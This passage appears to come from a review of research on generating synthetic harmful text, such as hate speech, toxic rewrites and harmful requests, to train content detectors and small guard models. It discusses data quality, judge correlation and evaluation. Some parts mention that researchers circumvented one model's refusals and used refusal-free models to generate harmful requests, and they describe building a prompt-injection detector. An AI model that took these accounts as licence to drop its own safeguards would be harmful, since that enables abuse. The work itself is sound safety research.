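A high score for variety isn't always good, since gibberish can score high too. Claude wrote only 2.4% of the texts in PersonaHate, but its texts were the closest match for 5.8% of the range of meanings that the eight generators covered. Zhang and colleagues count this as a useful contribution, but some of it may come from disguised refusals, which were most common in Claude's output and would also look distinctive.

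### A narrow stock of insults

In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had five open-weight models make inoffensive texts toxic, the reverse of SynthDetoxM, where models made toxic posts harmless. The five models had been altered not to refuse, so refusals are an unlikely explanation for poor results.

The texts came from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic comments with neutral rewrites, and from a set of negative film reviews. The researchers took only the neutral side of ParaDetox. They trained a small language model on each set of pairs to turn the toxic version back into the original, and tested it on real comments from ParaDetox. The joint score combines the three scores to its left in the table. The synthetic rows are averages over the five generators.

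| Toxic side of the training pairs | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score | Distinct insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 | 390 |
| Generated from ParaDetox | 0.840 | 0.628 | 0.852 | 0.445 | 326 |
| Generated from film reviews | 0.849 | 0.509 | 0.789 | 0.341 | 360 |

All ten synthetic sets did worse than the human one. Joint scores ranged from 0.428 to 0.459 with ParaDetox and from 0.322 to 0.362 with film reviews. Pletenev and colleagues blame a narrow vocabulary. The human data contained 390 distinct insults, compared with 293 to 386 in the synthetic sets. One generator, Qwen3 32B, used one swearword 15,413 times, while the most common swearword in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

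Their tables give this explanation little support. The set with only 293 insults scored 0.451, while one with 386, almost as many as the human data, scored 0.338. Across the ten synthetic sets, the correlation between the number of insults and the joint score is −0.62, but it should be positive if the explanation is right. Much of the negative correlation comes from the difference between the two sources, and among the five ParaDetox sets alone the correlation is close to zero.

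Overuse of one word doesn't explain the scores either. Among the five most common toxic words in each collection, the top word accounts for 42% of uses in the human data, 41% in the smaller Llama 3 model's ParaDetox-style output and 56% in Qwen3 32B's. If those counts come from the ParaDetox versions, Qwen3 32B produced better training data than the Llama model despite being more repetitive, with a joint score of 0.455 against 0.434.

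Loss of meaning better explains the larger drop. With film reviews, similarity was 20% lower than with human data, while fluency was 9% lower and non-toxicity 4% lower. Pletenev and colleagues observe that adding abuse to an already negative text often distorts it. A model trained on such pairs learns to change the meaning while it removes the insults. Film reviews also differ from the test comments, which could lower the score even if people had written the toxic versions.

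The smaller drop, with ParaDetox, came mostly from lower non-toxicity, meaning the trained model left more abuse in place. The generated abuse probably differed from the real abuse in some way that a count of insults doesn't capture.

These results apply only partly to detectors, because the trained model rewrites text instead of classifying it. A detector can learn from a toxic film review even if the review no longer matches its original. Insults absent from the generated data could matter more, because the detector may fail to flag posts that use them.

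The paper's side-by-side "human evaluation" adds little because GPT-4.1 was the judge. It chose the output of the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and 51% is practically even.

### Text that is too clean

According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, generated requests tend to be grammatically uniform and more explicit than what people type. Models also tended to write longer requests than asked. The developers sorted requests into bands by length and adjusted the mix to compensate for models writing about one band too long. Translation often turns a terse, slangy request into a polished sentence, so HaloGuard's translators had to name the tone of the original first and then keep to it.

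Researchers usually measure realism by asking readers whether a person wrote a text, or how natural it sounds. Readers took most of ToxiGen's statements for human writing, and rated PersonaHate's texts only slightly less natural than real posts. But a text that convinces a reader can still contain patterns that a detector picks up. A stricter test is to train a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated texts and see whether it can tell new ones apart. If it is right only half the time, it has found no usable difference.

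Such patterns are most harmful when all the generated texts have the same label. If the forum's developers generate their sales posts but use real posts for everything else, a detector that reacts to good punctuation will do very well on held-out texts from the same mixture. But it will miss a real sales post like "6 toms 2 quid pm me" and flag a carefully written question about blight. The patterns also differ between generators. In an earlier collection of synthetic hate speech, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's texts were coherent but formulaic, while those from OPT, an older model from Meta, included unfinished sentences and pieces of the prompt.

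Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, showed that training on generated text leaves a trace in a classifier's behaviour. They trained small classifiers on real text, generated text or both, for three tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and detecting spam. They then tried to work out from a classifier's answers whether its training data had included generated text. The auditor gives the classifier 200 new generated texts and calculates its average confidence in the correct labels:

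A = (1/n) Σᵢ C(xᵢ, yᵢ).

Here n is 200, and C(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label yᵢ for text xᵢ. If A is above a threshold, the auditor concludes that the training data included generated text. The auditor sets the threshold using 20 other classifiers whose training data is known. This method was right 86.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked almost as well on classifiers trained on mixtures of real and generated text as on those trained on generated text alone.

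The classifiers had evidently learned something specific to generated text, but that didn't necessarily make them worse. Wu and colleagues had chosen their prompts so that classifiers trained on generated text would be about as accurate on real text as the other classifiers. They suggest that generated texts fit their categories more neatly than real ones do, which is consistent with the criticism of explicitness in the HaloGuard paper. Their synthetic data also covered every label, so a machine-like style wasn't a sign of any particular label. A detector whose only generated examples are harmful is at greater risk of treating that style as a sign of harm, but none of the three tasks involved harmful text.

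Chu and colleagues provide some evidence that machine wording matters little. They gave nine language models their 184 rewritten 4chan posts and the originals, along with the nine ordinary tasks. For each model, the average number of tasks that led to harmful output differed by less than 0.1 between real and rewritten posts, and they found no significant difference. But they asked for rewrites that kept the meaning, and left out those that became too mild. The experiment also tested how language models respond to reworded posts, so it doesn't show what a detector would learn from them or from posts that a generator invented.

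### Models as judges

To measure label fidelity, researchers have people label a sample and compare the results. Simple agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common, so many papers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q),

where p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues had three people label each of 400 texts. The majority agreed with the collection's label for 87% of the texts, a kappa of 0.73. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other much less, with an average kappa of 0.41. All three people gave the same answer for 281 texts, and the collection's label matched it for 276. For the other 119, the collection's label matched the majority's in only about 72 cases, or 61%. The labels are therefore very reliable for clear cases and not much better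 than chance for disputed ones, although a two-to-one vote is a weak standard to judge them by.

Four of the six automated judges behind those labels (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 2 9B) are also among the eight generators. Their four votes are enough to label a text hateful, even if the two dedicated moderation tools disagree. This is circular because a model that doesn't recognise a coded insult is unlikely to write it when asked for hate speech, and will also mislabel it when another generator writes it. The detector then learns the same mistake. The paper doesn't report whether the judges treated their own texts differently from those of other models.

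Using several judges to cancel out individual errors brought only a small gain. On human-labelled posts from HateXplain, the panel had an F1 of 82.1%, compared with 81.8% for the best single judge. The test excluded posts that were offensive without being hateful, which made it easier than labelling real posts. Even then, about a quarter of the posts that the panel called hateful were harmless according to the human labels.

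Judges add little when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families. Most of the tests involved natural language inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

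independent votes. On the main dataset, r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. With the same correlation, PersonaHate's six judges would be worth about two votes, though nobody has measured the correlation for hate speech.

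Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of two models built specifically for scoring. Possible causes include similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but the paper's data can't distinguish between them.

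### Refusals stored as data

Some mislabelled texts are refusals that a filter missed. When HaloGuard's developers had models translate requests into other languages, one model refused in Swahili. The filter checked only for English phrases, so the refusal entered the corpus labelled as an ordinary harmless request. A single record like this does little damage, because a polite refusal is harmless. If it were labelled harmful, it would teach the detector to flag apologies. In either case, the corpus lacks the intended translation. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the translating models typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful requests in each language, so a weak filter could let in many of these records.

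The developers replaced the phrase search with a comparison of meanings. A multilingual model converts each translation x into a list of numbers, e(x), and the filter compares it with 16 standard refusals, r₁ to r₁₆, written in several languages. It discards the translation if

max cos(e(x), e(rⱼ)) > 0.72, with the maximum over the 16 refusals.

Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the threshold lies near the middle of a wide gap. Because the comparison is based on meaning, it can detect refusals in languages other than those of the 16 phrases. It still misses diluted output, as a phrase search does.

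A second filter removes text in which a model keeps repeating itself, a problem in over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output. It discards any translation of eight or more words that has a type-token ratio below 0.40 or contains the same pair of adjacent words at least four times.

To catch translations that softened the harmful content, the developers had another model check whether each one kept the intent and detail of the original. In a trial with Amharic, this check rejected 29 of 30 translations that people had reviewed and found accurate. The developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so nothing in those languages catches a translation that is too mild. Model checks may be least reliable in the languages where real examples are hardest to find.

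### BARRED's debates

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, try to make a model judge's verdict more reliable by having it face an opponent. Their method starts from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. It works as follows:

1. The generator lists ways in which cases can differ, such as the order of events in a conversation, to keep the data varied.
2. The program picks one of these variations and a label. The generator then writes a borderline case that should have that label, with a reason.
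3. An advocate argues for the label and never changes its position.
4. Two judges assess the case, read the arguments and may change their minds in a second round.
5. If both judges agree with the intended label after either round, the case enters the training set. Otherwise, the generator revises it in response to their objections, and the program discards it after a fixed number of failures.

One of the policies tells a customer service agent what to do when a user sends the same message three times. The generator wrote a conversation that was supposed to have too little repetition to trigger the rule. In it, the user asks three similar questions about a bet, one of them with its meaning reversed. One judge thought all three amounted to the same message, and the generator then replaced one with an unrelated question. This revision made the label more likely to be correct, but it also made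 the case easier to classify. If many revisions work like this, the debate makes labels more reliable partly by removing the borderline cases that the method was meant to produce.

The checks made a large difference. The table gives the accuracy of detectors trained on the resulting data, for a task that the paper doesn't name.

| Check on the generated examples | Human-curated test | Synthetic test |
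|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| One model criticises and revises its own work | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Self-criticism was no better than no check at all, and Mazza and Levi suggest that a model working alone tends to confirm its first judgement. The two test columns also show that synthetic test data can make a detector look better than it is. People had verified the labels in both tests, but the detector trained with debate scored 14 points higher on the synthetic one.

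The debate is still circular, because GPT-5 mini is the generator, the advocate and both judges. If it misinterprets the policy in one role, it is likely to do so in the others. However, one result suggests that a model trained on its output doesn't repeat all of its mistakes. On a test of whether a text contains health advice, GPT-5 mini classified 73% of the human-curated examples correctly. A smaller model trained on 1,000 examples that GPT-5 mini had written and debated classified 89% correctly. This may be because writing a clear example for a given label is easier than classifying an example that someone else wrote. On the other three tasks, the trained model and GPT-5 mini were within two points of each other.

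The four tasks cover repeated messages, employees' locations, research plans and health advice, all of which an aligned model will readily write about. None involves hate speech. With hate speech, the generator could refuse or tone down its output before any debate began, and the judges would have to decide questions that people often disagree about.

### What a human check costs

A basic human check takes little time. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 385 randomly chosen texts, whatever the size of the collection. If three people each spend ten seconds on every text, that is just over three hours of work in total. A separate estimate for each of PersonaHate's 34 groups would require about 13,000 texts and 109 hours, still far less than labelling the whole collection by hand.

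Such a sample measures the errors but doesn't correct the rest of the collection. A good way to start correcting it is to check the texts on which the judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right only 63% of the time when the nine models were split, compared with 91% when they were unanimous. The random sample is still necessary because checking only the disagreements would miss mistakes that all the judges share.

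## Whether detectors trained on synthetic data do better on real text

The last premise is that detectors trained on synthetic harmful data work on real text. Whether it holds depends partly on how the synthetic data is used. Suppose the gardening forum's developers have 1,000 generated sales posts. They could train on these instead of their real posts, perhaps because they can't share the real ones with a contractor. They could add the generated posts to the real ones. Or they may have only the generated posts, because the forum opened yesterday. If a generated post improves a detector half as much as a real one does, it is a poor replacement, but it is still useful alongside real posts and much better than having no training data.

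### What a fair test needs

A detector can learn patterns specific to a generator's text, so a test written by the same kind of generator will overstate how well it performs. A fair test therefore uses text that people wrote. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, all four guard models reach an F1 of at least 94% on tests that language models wrote by much the same method as the training data. The largest model reaches 91.3% on a test adapted from five public datasets, but even that test is mostly machine text, because the developers used machine translation to turn 562 English requests into 3,435.

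If a developer adds 30,000 synthetic texts to 1,000 real ones, comparing the resulting detector with one trained on only the 1,000 real texts shows whether the addition helped. Comparing it with a detector trained on 31,000 real texts shows how useful synthetic texts are relative to real ones. The developer should also compare it with a detector trained on the real texts plus simple edits of them, such as swapped words, because those edits take almost no effort to make.

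Finally, each detector needs several training runs, since scores vary with the random starting values and the order of the texts. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, and each of two detectors has n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

s√(2/n).

With a standard deviation of two points and five runs per detector, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so a difference of less than about three points could easily be chance. Many of the reported gains are smaller than that. Each of the main studies meets some of these conditions, but none meets all.

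### Replacing real data

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, applied the method Wullach and colleagues had used with GPT-2 to Curie, a version of GPT-3. They used four English hate speech datasets, one of German toxic comments and one of patronising language. For each dataset, they trained one copy of Curie on the toxic texts and another on the harmless ones, and had each copy write at least 40,000 new texts. They then kept only the texts that a detector trained on the real data assigned to the intended label with a confidence of at least 0.7.

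Detectors trained only on the synthetic texts did significantly worse than detectors trained only on the real ones in 4 of 12 comparisons, and significantly better in none. The largest drop was on Davidson, a collection of tweets, where macro-F1 fell from 92.4 to 45.7.

The other eight comparisons are weak evidence that synthetic data is as good as real data. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, macro-F1 fell from 70.5 with real data to 50.7 with synthetic data, but the real-data scores varied so much between runs that even this drop wasn't statistically significant. One German detector gave every comment the same label. The comparisons also favoured the synthetic data, because Curie had trained on the real texts that the researchers used to test the detectors, so some of its output may have closely resembled the test texts.

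Rewriting real posts works much better. Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don’t Augment, Rewrite?*, had Llama 2, an aligned open-weight model, reword posts from two datasets. They made at least nine versions of each post and threw out near-copies and versions that a detector trained on the original posts mislabeled. They then picked one of the remaining versions of each post at random. The table gives F1 on abusive text, averaged over five runs.

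| Training data | Texts | Test from the same dataset | Test from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, original | 2,161 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| Offensive tweets, paraphrased | 1,444 | 70.6 | 60.7 |
| Offensive tweets, made more informal | 1,557 | 71.3 | 61.1 |
| Hate speech posts, original | 3,013 | 68.8 | 26.0 |
| Hate speech posts, paraphrased | 2,435 | 69.4 | 42.3 |
| Hate speech posts, made more informal | 2,587 | 69.7 | 38.1 |

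When trained and tested on the same dataset, detectors did about as well with the rewritten posts as with the originals, although there were fewer rewritten posts. The 16-point gain on the other dataset is harder to interpret. Casula and colleagues suggest that rewriting removes words peculiar to one dataset, so the detector has to rely on more general signs of abuse. In the original tweets, the words most typical of the abusive label were mainly swearwords, but after paraphrasing they included "person" and "individual". The filter may also have contributed by removing posts with doubtful labels. Training a detector on the original versions of the posts that passed the filter would separate the two explanations. But on HateCheck, a suite of hand-built test cases, the detector trained on informal versions of the tweets scored 49.0, compared with 57.3 for the one trained on the originals.

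Rewriting doesn't save any labelling, since every synthetic post takes its label from a real one, but researchers could share the rewritten posts. An annotator checked 100 rewritten tweets of each type and couldn't find the source of any of them with a search engine, whereas searching for the original wording found about 60% of the tweets that were still online. Sharing rewritten posts would help with datasets that now consist only of ID numbers, if someone still has the original text.

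### Adding to real data

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz also mixed their synthetic texts with the real ones. The table gives their best macro-F1 with and without synthetic data.

| Dataset | Share of toxic texts that passed the filter | Real data only | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4% | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| GermEval (German) | 13% | 81.3 | 76.0 |
| Founta | 13% | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| Patronising language | 23% | 71.8 | 73.7 |
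| HatEval | 55% | 49.0 | 46.9 |
| Stormfront | 57% | 83.6 | 81.3 |

Synthetic data helped only with patronising language, even though the last column had the advantage of showing the best of six attempts instead of four. These are single runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz think a harm filter in GPT-3 probably limited what it would write. Their filtering results don't fit this explanation well. More than half of the texts generated for Stormfront and HatEval, which are both about hate, passed the detector used to filter them. Only 23% passed for patronising language, which a harm filter should hardly affect. The difference may depend more on how strict each detector was.

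They also report several mistakes. Of the 609 German test comments, 75 were also in the training data, and some Spanish text got into the data used to train Curie for HatEval. Their comparison with Wullach and colleagues, whose baseline scores were lower, also seems to mix two measures. Their own figures are macro-F1, but every F1 they quote from the earlier study is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it, as it would be for the hate label alone. Their detectors' lead may therefore be smaller than it seems.

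Casula and Tonelli have studied this question twice. In *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (2023), they called the benefit of generated data "unreliable" and its effect on which words a detector relies on unpredictable. For their later study, *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, they started with 1,000 real posts and tried to add about 30,000 synthetic ones. They used six open-weight models in 24 set-ups and compared the results with a simpler method called Easy Data Augmentation, which replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. They averaged scores over five runs.

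| Added to 1,000 real posts | Macro-F1 | F1 on hate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3 | 65.2 |
| Copies of the same posts | 77.3 | 65.3 |
| Random word edits | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Text from language models, average of 24 set-ups | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Text from language models, best macro-F1 | 80.1 | 70.1 |

Text from the language models helped the detector a little, but no model's text improved its ability to find hate more than the random edits did. The edits can't introduce a new argument or a new target, so their success suggests that a detector with only 1,000 examples gains mainly from seeing them in slightly varied forms. The study doesn't include a detector trained on 31,000 real posts, though the source collection has more than 35,000.

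Casula and Tonelli named the target group in the prompt, hoping to improve detection for neglected groups. This raised macro-F1 in only 4 of 12 comparisons. F1 on religious hate rose from 48.5 to 58.9 with the best language-model set-up, but to 60.1 with the random edits. That set-up beat the random edits in only one of the seven target categories, age.

### Teaching a small guard model

Good guard models can be too large for a phone, and small ones trained on the same data tend to do worse on unfamiliar requests. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic requests to train a "student" with 435 million parameters to match the judgements of a larger "teacher", Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion.

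The student trains on an existing labelled dataset, WildGuardMix, together with the synthetic requests. Its penalty for each text is

L = (1 − λ) KL(p‖q) + λC(y, q), where KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Here p is the teacher's estimate of the probability that the text is harmful, q is the student's estimate, y is the label, C is the cross-entropy penalty and λ is 0.5. The KL term is zero when the two models agree. Lee and colleagues got the best results by rounding p to 0 or 1. If p is 1, the KL term becomes −ln q, so the student learns from two labels with equal weight, y and the teacher's rounded p. If people labelled a text harmful and the teacher classifies it as harmless, the combined penalty is lowest at q = 0.5. For synthetic texts, both labels come from the teacher.

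The researchers circumvented the refusals of Gemma 1.1, a two-billion-parameter model, and had it write 100,000 harmful requests. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each request, and the teacher labelled the results. The table shows averages over four public tests and three runs.

| Detector | Parameters | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 70.8 | 77.2 |
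| Student, existing data only | 435 million | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| Student, plus random word edits | 435 million | 71.3 | 81.6 |
| Student, plus HarmAug | 435 million | 73.6 | 83.6 |

The student costs about a quarter as much to run as its teacher ($0.022 against $0.083 for one of the test sets) and needs 12% of the memory. However, it already had a higher F1 than the teacher before it was trained on any synthetic requests. Training on the synthetic requests raised its F1 by 0.9 points and its average precision by 4.0, twice the gain in average precision from the random edits.

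Almost all of that gain came from two tests. Average precision rose by 9.2 points on OpenAI's moderation test and by 7.2 on ToxicChat, both of which consist of requests without answers. It barely changed on HarmBench and fell by 0.7 points on the test portion of WildGuardMix, the dataset the student had trained on. The synthetic requests evidently helped with text that the existing data covered badly. Returns diminished as the number of synthetic requests rose from 20,000 to 100,000. Using a larger generator, Llama 3.1 8B, was no better, giving an average precision of 81.9.

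### How PersonaHate makes its texts differ

PersonaHate is a much larger attempt to generate hate speech for training. Zhang and colleagues get variety by prompting each generator to write as a particular kind of person. They used GPT-4o to describe the sort of person who might have written each of 305,616 posts from 4chan's politics board, most of them hostile. After removing near-duplicates, they had 257,473 descriptions. They then added 200,000 descriptions of people with all kinds of jobs and interests from an existing collection.

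They then chose 2,285 descriptions that were as different as possible. Starting from a random one, a program repeatedly adds the description i that maximises

min [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)], with the minimum over all descriptions j already chosen.

Suppose the program has chosen a tomato grower and a rose grower, and the next candidates are a second tomato grower and a beekeeper. The second tomato grower is 0.1 from the first and 0.9 from the rose grower, and the beekeeper is 0.4 from both. The program picks the beekeeper, because the beekeeper's nearest neighbour is further away, even though the second tomato grower has the larger average distance.

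The eight generators wrote in the voices of these people, and the team drew its balanced training set of 67,452 texts from the results.

The descriptions made the texts more varied. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance between texts rose from 0.42 with direct requests to 0.58 with the descriptions, and the fill distance, where lower is better, fell from 0.81 to 0.67. People who differed more produced texts that differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Hateful texts about the same group were 0.58 apart on average, compared with 0.51 in HateBenchSet, an earlier synthetic collection that used fixed templates.

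Readers judged 59% of the synthetic texts and 77.5% of the real posts to be human-written, so they could tell the two apart, but not well.

The paper reports conflicting hate rates for GPT-4o mini, which makes it hard to say how much the 4chan descriptions and the general ones each contributed. The conflict doesn't directly affect the detector results.

### How well PersonaHate's detectors work

DeBERTa-v3, a small language model with 184 million parameters, had no earlier training on hate speech. After training on PersonaHate, it averaged an F1 of 77.5% over four tests. With a prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78.6%, but DeBERTa classified texts 96 times as fast.

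But one of the four tests is HateBenchSet, which language models wrote. DeBERTa scored 88.9% on it, and no more than 78.8% on any of the others. On the three human-written tests, it averages 73.7%, compared with 75.2% for Claude. Cardiff-RoBERTa, an existing detector of similar size trained on 13 English hate speech datasets, averages 77.1% on those three. The older human data still looks like the better choice for a developer who wants a general English detector.

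The team also trained existing models further on PersonaHate. The table gives F1 before and after this training, averaged over five runs. The first four models had already been trained to detect toxic or hateful text.

| Model | Four tests, before | Four tests, after | Human-written tests, before | Human-written tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 71.1 | 75.4 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 71.4 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
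| LFTW-RoBERTa | 75.2 | 77.3 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 78.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 78.4 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.9 | 78.7 | 37.3 | 76.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these gains that PersonaHate adds something existing training data lacks. For the two strongest existing detectors, the gain disappears when the machine-written test is excluded. The Llama models improved at least as much on human writing as on all four tests together. Part of that improvement must come from learning the task itself, which real examples could also have taught them. The paper doesn't compare PersonaHate with an equal amount of real data or with simple edits, so it can't show how much of the improvement is specific to PersonaHate.

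The tests also aren't entirely independent of the training data. The team used posts from HateXplain, one of the human-written tests, to decide that four of the six judges had to agree before a text counted as hateful. That probably helped only slightly, because they chose among just four thresholds.

Variety seems to matter more than quantity, at least up to a point. With 10,000 training texts about five groups, using eight generators instead of one raised DeBERTa's average F1 from 72.4 to 76.4. Using all 67,000 texts and 34 groups added only 1.2 more points. Training on 20,000 texts about ten groups gave 74.3, lower than the eight-generator set half that size, so rankings based on the smaller differences are unreliable.

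### Starting with no examples

Bank chatbots need detectors for rules that no public dataset covers. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), from JPMorgan Chase, builds two from written policies and harmless customer queries, without any real violations. One detects prompt injection (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions), and the other detects questions outside the chatbot's topic. A generator writes violations, and a second model compares each with a real query, predicts which is synthetic and explains why. The explanations go into the generator's next instructions, so that its texts gradually become more realistic.

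The test data consisted entirely of real queries that people had labelled. The table gives macro-F1.

| Detector | Prompt injection | Off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 with a written prompt | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on a single round of synthetic data | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on Fence's data | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Every harmful training text was synthetic and every harmless one was real. This arrangement is the most likely to make a detector react to the style of machine-written text. The prompt injection detector evidently still worked, perhaps because of the repeated comparison with real queries.

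The result for off-topic queries is less impressive. A detector that never flagged anything would be correct on about 77% of the 200 test queries, and the trained one was correct on about 76%. GPT-5.2 did so badly on the same task that its prompt, which another model wrote, may have been at fault. The test also included only 46 off-topic queries, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) compared detectors trained on synthetic examples with detectors trained on a similar number of real ones. The detectors had to recognise text of a kind they weren't meant to judge, such as a maths problem sent to a toxicity detector. The table gives the share of this text that each detector wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of the text it was meant to judge.

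| Foreign text | No foreign examples, best method | Synthetic examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| ToxiGen statements | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

In the last two rows, the detector had to separate those harms from other unethical content in the same collection. Synthetic examples were always better than none. They were as good as real ones when the difference was obvious, but clearly worse when it was subtle.

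Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with new targets of hate, generating 540 labelled texts about six topics, including masks, vaccines and the Russia–Ukraine war. On a benchmark of posts about the same topics, training on these texts raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 from 61.0 to 76.7 and Cardiff-RoBERTa's from 61.1 to 72.7. The best commercial model, GPT-4o mini, scored 69.8.

Quick updates like this could shorten the temporal lag, but the generators were newer than the events, so their training data probably covered those events. Some commercial models also missed nearly all the hateful posts on certain topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 3% of those about age, which suggests a narrower definition of hate than the benchmark's. Training on data that is half hateful may have helped partly by making the detectors more likely to flag posts, which a lower threshold can also do. The results don't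 include a detector trained on 540 real posts for comparison.

### Why the gains differ so much

Synthetic data seems to help most when a policy spells out what is forbidden or when real examples are missing, and least when harm is a matter of judgement and developers already have real data. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and HaloGuard, which both start from a written policy, fit this pattern. So does the difference between GRAID, which added about ten points when sorting requests by kind of harm, and ToxiGAN, which added two or three on hate speech.

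Policy may matter because a specific rule leaves less room for disagreement about what counts as harmful. If a rule forbids advice on buying restricted chemicals, a generator can write a text that breaks it, and most readers will agree that it does. But whether a bitter remark about immigrants is hateful depends on who is judging. The generator may apply a different standard from the people who labelled the test data, and the detector then learns the wrong one.

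Synthetic data does not always do worse on subjective tasks, however. Patronising language is highly subjective, yet it was the only kind of text on which Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz's mixed data helped. That gain was under two points in a single run, so it may be noise. Casula and colleagues report a more serious exception. Their rewritten posts matched the originals on offensive language and hate speech, which they note contradicts earlier work. Their method keeps the human labels, so the difficulty with subjective harm may lie more in labelling the text than in writing it.

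Fence's off-topic detector is an exception because it had a written policy and no real violations to learn from, yet still did poorly. A policy can define the allowed topic precisely, but every question outside that topic is then a violation, and 250 synthetic questions can't cover that range.

Some of the pattern also comes from the baselines that studies choose. Studies of new policies usually measure the gain over an untrained or prompted model, while studies of hate speech measure it over a detector that has already learned from real posts. PersonaHate makes both comparisons with the same synthetic data and the same kind of harm. On human-written tests, the data added 39 points to Llama 3.2 3B and nothing to LFTW-RoBERTa, which had already been trained to detect hate speech. The amount of relevant training a model has already had can therefore produce a very large difference by itself.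 To find out whether an explicit policy also matters, researchers would have to start detectors for both kinds of harm with the same number of real examples.
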